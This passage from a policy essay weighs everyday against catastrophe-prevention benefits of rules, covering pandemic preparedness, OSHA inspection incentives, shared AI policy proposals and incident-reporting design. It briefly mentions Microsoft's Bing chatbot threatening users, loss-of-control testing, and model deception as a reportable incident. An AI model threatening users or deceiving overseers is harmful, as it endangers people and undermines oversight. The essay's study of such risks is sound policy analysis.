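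Some ways of making protection last require little or no everyday benefit to the public. Tabarrok proposes that the US government put $250 billion of bonds into a pandemic trust fund. At 3% interest, the fund would provide $7.5 billion a year without a new budget decision each time. That is more than the $5 billion a year that Glennerster and colleagues estimate it would cost to maintain spare vaccine capacity. Tabarrok concedes that the fund is partly an accounting fiction, since a later Congress could change the law. But Congress would have to act to take the money away, whereas California's hospitals needed someone to renew their funding every year.

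Tabarrok also favours contracts like those the US Defense Department has made with vaccine manufacturers. The department pays upfront, and the company agrees to keep production capacity available for as long as 25 years. In ordinary times the company can use the factory for its own products, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the equipment working. This everyday benefit goes to a single company, and voters may never hear of it, but the company would notice immediately if the government tried to end the arrangement, and it has a contract to enforce.

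## How everyday benefits can pull a rule away from catastrophe

A company that makes its own medicines in a reserve vaccine factory may come to care more about the medicines than about preparing for an emergency. Public agencies' priorities can shift in the same way. Staff who enforce a rule can count its everyday benefits and report them each year, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. Over time, staff may do more of the everyday work and less of the catastrophe prevention that legislators wanted the rule for.

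### How effort moves to what people can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled employees who divide their attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. If only the measured tasks raise pay, employees will shift their time to them, however much the employer values the others. For this reason, critics of paying teachers by test scores argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. A fixed wage can even be best, provided employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

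Managers of safety inspectors need figures to defend their budgets. Suppose an inspectorate has 100 staff-days a year. Resolving a minor fault takes one day and prevents $5,000 of harm. A full review of the most dangerous plant takes 40 days, resolves one problem, and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million explosion from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Use of the 100 days | Problems closed | Everyday harm prevented | Expected explosion losses avoided | Total value |
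|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on minor faults | 100 | $500,000 | None | $500,000 |
| 60 on minor faults, 40 on the review | 61 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |

The second plan is worth $300,000 more but closes 39 fewer problems. If ministers judge the inspectorate by closures, its head will choose the first plan, and in 999 years out of 1,000 the review would have prevented nothing. In the break-even calculation, the share of the risk that a rule removes was fixed. Here that share depends on how staff spend their time, and under the first plan it is zero.

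For years the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), measured enforcement mainly by the number of completed inspections. This "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections", according to *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System* (Kapust, 2019). From the 2016 fiscal year, the agency instead awarded one point for an ordinary inspection and seven for a process-safety inspection, which looks for ways that a refinery or chemical plant could explode or leak.

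National Law Review's *Complex OSHA Inspections to Get More Attention Under New Enforcement Weighting* predicted more inspections of refineries and chemical plants as a result. Figures from OSHA (2019) and OSHA's *2019 Enforcement Summary* show 238 process-safety inspections in the first year, then 137, 231 and 172 in the next three, out of more than 30,000 inspections a year. The figures show no upward trend, but they can't show whether there were fewer of these inspections before the points began.

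The agency then changed the points so that process-safety inspections earned five and planned inspections for common causes of death, such as falls and electrocution, earned three. OSHA estimated the time each type of inspection takes by combining working hours with the time a case stays open. The group that includes falls took half as much time as an average inspection, and the group that includes process safety took two and a half times as much. An office would therefore earn six points on falls, or two on process safety, in the time an average inspection takes. An office that wanted a high score would still send its inspectors to building sites. These weights may be right, since falls kill workers every year.

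Before an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the company and its regulator, OSHA, both paid most attention to ordinary injuries. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record when it happened, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) review *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that companies at the time relied on counts of slips, trips and falls rather than signs that a plant might explode. BP had also made budget cuts that affected training and fire drills. OSHA concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, an investigator said in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

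Many sites with good injury records never explode, so the lunch proves little about what caused the disaster. But the unit that exploded had a long history of fires and releases of flammable material. Those smaller events were also common enough to track, and managers would have learned far more about the danger from them than they did from sprained ankles.

### Whether everyday institutions can handle an emergency

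Alex Tabarrok doubts that one institution can handle both everyday problems and emergencies, even with better measures. In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance*, an extract from his 2025 paper, he argues that an agency shaped by day-to-day politics develops a culture and procedures that don't suit emergencies. Reorganizing it won't help much. The United States created the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks to overcome fragmented responsibility, and the government still responded badly to COVID-19. Tabarrok prefers temporary partnerships between government and business, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, and Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. Both worked outside the normal rules on hiring and procurement.

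*Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure* supports part of his diagnosis. It argues that American officials put the short-term wishes of a weary public ahead of long-term welfare when deciding on vaccines, masks and ventilation standards. If so, even a measure as useful in ordinary times as ventilation can lose out to short-term politics during an emergency.

The opposite view is that a system in daily use already has trained staff and working equipment when an emergency comes. Tabarrok's own paper contains some of the best evidence for this. Conversable Economist quotes his account of the US stockpile, which held about 35 million N95 masks at the start of the pandemic, 1% of the number needed. Many were more than ten years old and rotting. If hospitals had taken masks for daily use from the stockpile and replaced them, the masks would not have gotten that old. Tabarrok also recommends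 testing sewage for viruses. The same laboratories can track influenza, norovirus and salmonella, so they would have samples to test every week, even when there is no emergency.

Tabarrok asks why the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which made 60 million Americans ill, wasn't enough practice for the 2020 pandemic. But one pandemic 11 years earlier isn't regular practice, so the example is weak evidence against relying on institutions that do similar work every week.

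Warp Speed's success is better evidence for temporary bodies, though it has other explanations. The programme was by far the largest investment in COVID-19 vaccines (Conversable Economist, *Some Economics of Pandemic Vaccination*, 2023), so money may explain its success as much as organization does. It also depended on permanent institutions. The virologist Angela Rasmussen points out in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness* (Faust and Rasmussen) that government researchers could start on a vaccine in January 2020 because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses. The Food and Drug Administration, which Tabarrok considers rigid, also improvised during Warp Speed, according to his interview with the Niskanen Center (2022).

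The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Daily use keeps mask stocks fresh and laboratory staff in practice, but it doesn't prepare anyone to buy hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before the trials have finished. An official who did that in an ordinary year would probably lose their job. A temporary body may well be better at such decisions, but it can't detect the outbreak that leads a government to create it.

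### Replacing preparedness with general health

Everyday benefits can also become a reason to drop the emergency measure. In a November 2025 City Journal article, Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, called for a new approach to pandemics. They describe the old approach as collecting unfamiliar viruses from wild animals, testing in laboratories which ones might infect people, and developing and stockpiling vaccines and drugs against the most dangerous.

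Bhattacharya and Memoli argue that collecting or studying a virus could start the outbreak that scientists fear. They also argue that evolution is so hard to predict that the virus that eventually spreads will differ from those in the laboratory, and that nobody can test beforehand whether a vaccine protects people from it. They would rather study the diseases people already have and encourage people to exercise, stop smoking and control their blood pressure. A healthier population should cope better with any new virus, so nobody has to guess which one is coming.

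Much of this is reasonable. The chance of a laboratory accident counts against the research. General health has enormous everyday benefits, and it would also help in a pandemic that no scientist had foreseen. Seth Baum made a similar point about public health systems, but used it to argue for more protection against pandemics.

The physician Jeremy Faust agrees that healthier people would make the next pandemic less deadly, but asks why that should rule out research on new viruses. In their reply, Faust and Rasmussen also note that viruses kill fit people. Their best evidence is the COVID-19 vaccine. Earlier research on the SARS and MERS viruses helped scientists develop it within a year, although the new virus was different from both. Preparation can therefore be useful without an exact prediction, as long as researchers study the right family of viruses. Bhattacharya and Memoli say that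 scientists like Rasmussen, who study dangerous viruses, have an extreme conflict of interest, but that wouldn't change how the vaccine was developed.

The main example in Bhattacharya and Memoli's article is Sweden. They say it had the world's lowest excess deaths between March 2020 and December 2024, partly because Swedes are healthy. Faust calls that ranking unsupported, and adds that Swedes stayed at home voluntarily before vaccines arrived. Even if the ranking is correct, we can't separate the effect of health from the effects of behaviour and medical care by looking at one country. Bhattacharya and Memoli also offer no evidence that more encouragement from health agencies would make Americans much healthier.

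This approach has since become policy at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most of this research. *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026) removed pandemic preparedness from the institute's main aims and proposed to prepare for future outbreaks by treating common infections better. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported in February that about a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget paid for work on emerging diseases and biodefence, and that employees expected this work to become a lower priority.

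On the figures that Shulman and Thornley use, a $16 trillion pandemic once a century costs the United States an average of $160 billion a year. By a rough calculation, research costing $2.2 billion would break even if it reduced that loss by about 1.4%. If spending the same money on common diseases would bring $2 of benefit per dollar, the research would have to reduce the loss by 2.75% to do as well. Nobody can measure the reduction, but getting a vaccine a few months earlier could easily reduce the loss by more than either percentage.

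Vaccine research for likely threats might not cost that much. Conversable Economist quotes an estimate that taking one vaccine through early human trials for each of 11 high-risk viruses would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion in total. That list predates COVID-19 and included the first SARS virus.

Taubenberger and his co-authors want better vaccines for seasonal flu, which might also help in a flu pandemic but would do little against a new coronavirus. By the logic of the unbundling objection, general health programmes that pay for themselves in ordinary years, as many probably do, can be justified without the pandemic budget.

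### Whether advocates should admit their main reason

An advocate doesn't have to list every motive for supporting a policy, but leaving one out is misleading when it explains part of the cost. Someone who worries mainly about an engineered pandemic can truthfully tell a school board that air cleaners reduce colds. If they recommend machines twice as powerful as colds require because of the pandemic risk, and don't say so, the board would be paying for protection it hadn't heard about.

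Justifying a rule by its everyday benefits alone is also risky for its advocates, because people can check those benefits. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and its supporters promise $110 million a year in everyday benefits without mentioning catastrophe. Five years later, an evaluation finds only $60 million a year. Based on the argument legislators heard, the rule loses $40 million a year and they should repeal it. But if the rule also lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, it prevents another $50 million a year in expected losses and is worth keeping. Supporters who mention this only after the evaluation will sound as though they are inventing an excuse.

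Overstating the danger can damage trust too. In City Journal, Bhattacharya and Memoli accuse preparedness scientists of benefiting from frightening the public more than the evidence warrants. An opinion article from AIER, a free-market think tank, warns that officials lose public trust when they bluster without knowing the odds. Taubenberger and colleagues acknowledge that much of the public lost trust in the NIAID during COVID-19, though people had many reasons for that. None of this is direct evidence about advocates who play a danger down. Still, it is safer to publish both benefits from the start, with separate figures and an honest range for the uncertain one. That may lose the support of people who find talk of catastrophe far-fetched, including some who would have accepted the air cleaners just to prevent colds.

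### Protecting the emergency work

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The inspectorate could give 40 staff-days to a small team that reviews dangerous plants and has no quota of faults to close. Managers can also forbid the team to spend that time on anything else, since restricting competing work can have the same effect as rewarding the reviews.

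A separate budget does the same for money. During COVID-19 the US government spent some $60 billion on programmes to pay airline staff. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Tabarrok notes that airlines had lobbyists and knew which members of Congress to approach, whereas Warp Speed was new and had no established supporters there. One purpose of his pandemic trust fund is to provide emergency money that doesn't appear to come out of other programmes. But a separate budget is also easy to find and cut, as happened with California's mobile hospitals. It may be safer to share buildings and staff with a service people use every day, and reserve by law only the part needed in an emergency.

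Drills need similar protection because they interrupt everyday work and produce nothing anyone can sell. A sewage laboratory that tests for flu every week could receive an unfamiliar virus sample once a year, without warning, and report how long it took to raise the alarm. Officials could also practise decisions that never come up in ordinary years, such as who may suspend procurement rules and how quickly. That would partly answer Tabarrok's objection to permanent agencies.

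After Texas City, the oil industry created separate measures for catastrophic risk. Its 2010 standard sorts process-safety events and warning signs into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for use inside each plant. According to the CSB, BP began tracking fires, gas releases and overdue inspections. These happen often enough to count every year and are more closely related to explosions than slips and falls are. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide how serious an AI incident must be before a developer has to report it.

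Separate measures can still fail if the people in charge look at only one of them. An inspectorate that reserves 40 days for the dangerous plant will close 61 problems instead of 100, and a minister who sees only that total will think its performance has fallen by more than a third.

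## AI policies supported by people who disagree about catastrophe

The scenario *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In 2025, the two sides compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* and found that they wanted many of the same policies. Both sides agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the models, and that governments need more technical expertise.

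This agreement doesn't show that the policies have everyday benefits. Some people support a policy because it would be useful even if no catastrophe came, but others support it because it would help them find out whether one is coming, a reason they would lose if they became sure that AI was safe. The joint essay calls transparency beneficial "in a variety of worldviews" but doesn't estimate the benefit in any of them.

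### Resilience and "extraordinary" powers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the writer Derek Thompson praises the "normal technology" essay and accepts that the economic evidence so far mostly fits it. American growth was average when he wrote, and unemployment was below 5%. But he also asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. An AI model that can write its own code might build a better model, which would then build a better one still. Cars changed the world too, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of a 60% chance that AI will be building better versions of itself by 2028. The first country to reach this point might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

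Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson also points to threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to abilities that surprise even a model's developers. He concludes that such a technology needs "extraordinary" regulations, which would stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. If Thompson is right about the speed of change, everyday benefits are a weak basis for policy, because there may be few ordinary years in which a rule could prove useful.

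Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. By this standard, a law requiring incident reports is fairly mild. It burdens developers and is partly aimed at future harms, but a legislature has to pass it and it doesn't keep products off the market. An emergency order blocking a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three features.

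Voluntary testing before release also ranks low on their scale, since it could give defenders time to prepare. According to Lawfare, the White House set up a voluntary process in early June 2026 for developers to share models with the government before release.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to blocking models mainly because it wouldn't work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but governments could partly enforce them because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. To contain dangerous abilities, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and then restrict access to commercial ones. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages. Courts and officials later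 lifted the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and reward people who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material and track access to dangerous substances. Kapoor and Narayanan say the biological measures "help regardless of whether biorisks are from AI".

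A policy can be worth having even if AI is not dangerous, yet bring little benefit in an ordinary year. Criminals already attack hospital computers, so fixing security flaws in them brings an ordinary-times benefit. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works whether or not the buyer used AI, but its main purpose is to prevent biological attacks, so it does little in a year when nobody would have attempted one. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can therefore support both measures, but anyone who doubts that bioterrorism is likely has much less reason to pay for screening.

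Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because AI companies don't bear the cost. But taxpayers, hospitals and utilities would have to pay instead, and the essay doesn't estimate the cost or how much harm the spending would prevent. Better security might also be harder for a small hospital to afford than an audit would be for a large AI company.

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the neglect of resilience mainly to how government works, rather than to what voters reward. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many local organizations to act. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and doing so is "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that decades of added procedures and veto points have made the United States bad at the slower kind of policymaking. This is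 plausible, but it also counts against their proposal, which the same government would have to carry out. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides supported.

### The value of finding out first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend some of the same policies without relying on everyday benefits. They want governments to avoid heavy rules on AI for now and build up the ability to regulate it well later. Developers would first have to publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plans were adequate and whether it followed them. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and hire more experts. These measures take years to put in place, so a government that waited for unmistakable danger would probably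 start too late.

*Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Suppose strict controls on AI would cost $10 billion. They would prevent a $60 billion disaster if AI is dangerous and achieve nothing if it is safe. Suppose also that reports from developers would reveal, in time for the government to act, whether AI is dangerous.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Best choice without reports | Expected cost without reports | Expected cost with reports | Option value of reports |
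|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No controls | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | No controls | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | No controls | $6 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | Strict controls | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 100% | Strict controls | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |

People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and at 50% disagree about strict controls, but both should consider the reports worthwhile. This may explain much of the agreement between optimists and pessimists. The reports have no option value for people at either extreme, because nothing in them would change the decision.

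An ordinary-times benefit doesn't depend on these probabilities. If a report about a faulty medical chatbot leads its developer to fix it, patients gain even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock concede that their policies would "mostly be redundant" if progress levels off and radically more powerful AI is clearly not coming. They therefore claim option value and very little everyday benefit. A legislator who wanted both option value and everyday benefit would also have to collect reports of common failures, which may reveal little about extreme dangers.

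Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that a measure with a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important invention would be justified many times over, even if it were otherwise useless. But that depends on the size of the improvement, which they don't estimate. A very small improvement might not be worth a large cost, just as a rule that removes a very small share of the risk might not be.

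Their example of a light burden is a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They describe it as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The emails would have had to cover safety test results and each company's security measures, so the main burden would have been producing that information, unless the companies already produced it.

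Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, respond to people who want firm evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Although weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, they argue that it is a reason to require developers to collect and disclose information now, since this would produce the missing evidence.

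Casper and colleagues list 15 AI policies that people who disagree about catastrophe can support, including incident reporting and independent risk assessments. By their count, neither Britain nor the United States required either in February 2025. The policies aren't tied to any one danger, so reports could reveal discrimination or ordinary malfunctions as well as signs of a catastrophe. They are therefore more likely to have everyday benefits than a programme that prepares only for radically more powerful AI. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which could give companies a reason to improve even if legislators never read the reports.

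Evidence may not appear without a rule, because companies have reasons to keep quiet. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies about employees describing possible dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the documents in court. This is a good argument for additionality, because a company with that worry is unlikely to create such records voluntarily.

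Their answer to complaints about cost somewhat weakens that argument. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to practices such as risk assessments, so a legal duty might add little work. But if the companies keep those promises, the duty will also add little evidence. Most of the gain would come from companies that would otherwise have broken a promise or left out embarrassing results.

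### What the surveys measured

These essays show agreement among a few authors, some of whom were looking for common ground. Surveys reach more people, but their results are less consistent. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the views of 76 experts on 27 possible measures. The experts included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. In each of the survey's four risk areas, more than 60% of the experts agreed that these measures would be effective.

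Experts surveyed by RAND, an American research organization, were much less favourable towards mandatory audits. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, 24 participants based in the United States assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They considered mandatory audits among the least promising, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who can do what. By the end, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

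The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. The 2024 survey asked whether measures would reduce risks and were technically feasible. RAND asked which legal and policy approaches were desirable and feasible for changing developers' behaviour. An expert could believe that audits find dangerous faults and still doubt that a government should, or could, require them. RAND's participants also answered before California and New York passed their transparency laws, so their views on feasibility are somewhat out of date, and a panel of 24 is too small to represent American experts.

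Romanosky and colleagues asked only about preventing catastrophic harm, so their results don't cover everyday benefits. The 2024 survey is more relevant because one of its four risk areas was discrimination and bias, which can harm people every year. Most respondents thought that incident reporting and independent audits would be effective against discrimination and bias too. This suggests that the same measures could help prevent catastrophes and reduce everyday harms, but the evidence is experts' predictions, and nobody compared the measures' results with their costs.

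Researchers who study everyday harms from AI and those who study its extreme risks often work on the same problems without engaging with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed 3,555 papers, split about evenly between AI ethics and AI safety, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They used an AI model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's concerns with its own, then checked a sample of the scores by hand. Of the papers whose full text they could obtain, 95.4% didn't engage substantively with the other field. Of the rest, 72 acknowledged the other field's concerns without much engagement, 59 tried to build on common ground, and 32 mainly attacked its approach.

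A paper on AI ethics or AI safety may address a narrow technical problem and have no reason to discuss the other field, so leaving it out isn't evidence of opposition. The researchers who compared the two fields found overlapping work on transparency, auditing methods and gaps in governance. But ethics researchers mostly want governance to hold someone accountable for harm, whereas safety researchers put more weight on whether a system is technically reliable. An audit law could therefore satisfy one group and disappoint the other, depending on what the auditors have to check. Research that deliberately connected the two fields also tended to be about human values, and none of the 59 papers dealt with protecting systems against adversarial attacks.

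### Objections from both directions

Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, when its leaders thought the risks were too unclear for detailed rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such measures "are not enough". He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, but might find them easier to afford than a smaller competitor would.

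The option-value example shows why people who expect serious danger might reach this view. If the reports would reveal an existing danger only half the time, they would be worth $2.5 billion to someone who puts the chance of danger at 10%, but nothing to someone who puts it at 50%. Even if the reports revealed no danger, the second person would still put the chance at one in three, an expected loss of $20 billion, and would want the $10 billion controls.

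Many experts put the risk that high, or at least high enough to matter. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, and the rule costing $100 million a year in the earlier example broke even at 2% without any everyday benefits. The experts may have had smaller catastrophes in mind than the $500 billion one in that example, but people who accept figures like these don't need everyday benefits to justify a good deal of regulation.

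AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, also rejects the idea that governments should give "speculative" risks lower priority or wait to address them until they are more immediate. It supports audits, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, but doesn't accept that controlling AI systems would be enough without also training them to act in line with human values.

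Critics of regulation see reporting and auditing as a first step towards control. Bullock (2026) admits that to a libertarian, his proposal can look like giving the government a new tool and promising that it won't invent problems to use it on. He thinks most people should still prefer it to the status quo, partly because a well-informed government could act more precisely if the public suddenly demanded regulation. Winter and Bullock also left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They say the US government already appears to be misusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

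Casper and colleagues reply that reports can lead to stricter laws only if their contents persuade legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a fair answer to someone who fears that the evidence will be misread, but it won't reassure someone who expects officials to abuse any authority they gain. Within about a year, Amodei went from supporting disclosure to supporting a power to block releases. He says that new evidence of danger changed his mind, which is how the policy was supposed to work, but his change of position will look like confirmation to critics who opposed disclosure because they feared it would lead to licensing. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026) responded with "Yikes" when the US administration was considering an approval process like the one for medicines.

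Kapoor and Narayanan want anyone who proposes extraordinary powers to specify the limits of those powers, such as whether the government could restrict downloadable models or the movement of researchers. A law on reporting or audits could likewise specify what officials may do with the findings. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tighter control could also concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

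Limiting a law to reassure one side can make it useless to the other. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. But he writes that opponents of a bill did not change their minds when told that it placed no restrictions on open models in practice.

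## Incident reporting for AI

Most of the experts surveyed in 2024 predicted that incident reporting would reduce both everyday and catastrophic harms from AI. Its benefits in an ordinary year depend on which events companies have to report and what people do with the reports.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments, and one night the agent deletes the list of patients waiting for scans. Staff restore the list from a backup before anyone misses a scan, so this is a near miss. For it to make other patients safer, someone has to notice what the agent did and report it to an authority. Analysts there have to work out the cause and warn other hospitals. Then the hospitals, or the agent's developer, have to change something. If any later step fails, the report will have taken time without helping anyone.

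Most of the everyday benefits come at the end of this chain, when other hospitals check their backups or the developer fixes the fault. Some can come earlier, because a company that must report faults has a reason to look for them and to prevent the embarrassing ones. The same reports might reveal a dangerous ability before it causes a disaster, which would be a catastrophe benefit.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes weaknesses at most stages of handling AI incidents. Definitions of an incident are unclear, detection comes too late, companies have little incentive to disclose, and the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

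### What reporting has achieved elsewhere

Aviation has the best-known reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no regular way to pass the warning to pilots at TWA.

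The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. It handed the system to NASA a year later, since pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA's analysts issue alerts about hazards such as confusing charts.

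Nobody has shown how many crashes the system prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also gained better engines, flight simulators and collision warnings. Because reporting is voluntary, more reports of a mistake may mean only that more pilots are admitting it. The system's record is good evidence that people will report near misses when they trust the recipient, but much weaker evidence of how many lives their reports save.

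Some aviation reporting is close to complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. The reporting rate is probably high partly because bird strikes are easy to notice and rarely anyone's fault.

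Hospitals have a weaker record. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Reviewers searched medical records for cases in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals what had happened next.

| Step | Harmful events that reached it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers found harm in the records | 293 |
| Staff reported it within the hospital | 40 |
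| The hospital investigated | 28 |
| The hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 |

The biggest loss came at the reporting step, because staff did not report 86% of the events. For about three-fifths of all the events, staff did not think they needed to report the harm. But even perfect reporting would have achieved little if hospitals still made a change after only one report in eight.

England's health service was collecting around two million incident reports a year by the late 2010s. The safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in 2016 that health care had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, because software can generate reports far faster than people can study them.

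The best statistical evidence of an everyday benefit comes from laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

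The effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a breach notice may prompt people to look for fraud and complain about it, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Still, the study measured a reduction in an ordinary harm, and there is no such measurement for the aviation and hospital systems. The laws also work unusually directly. Notices go straight to the people at risk, who can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit, and no government analyst has to read them first. Companies that want to avoid sending notices have a reason to improve their security.

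### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers of any reporting system have to make. The table applies them to NASA's system and to the two AI laws already in force, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

| Choice | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
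|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, with penalties for failing to report | Oversight of developers |
| Who reports and who receives | Pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the state emergency office | Developers, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly safety, plus some thefts of models | Safety and rights |
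| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Actual harm, except for some deception by a model | Actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Confidential, with names removed | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Review and a yearly summary | Possible requests for information or corrective action |

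The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. A system for learning relies on people admitting mistakes, but a system for accountability uses those admissions to impose penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both purposes, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, alongside its powers to punish violations.

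According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California designed SB 53 to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The fourth row of the table matters most for that purpose, because aviation analysts learn mainly from events in which nobody was hurt, and the AI laws do not cover most such events.

### What developers have to report

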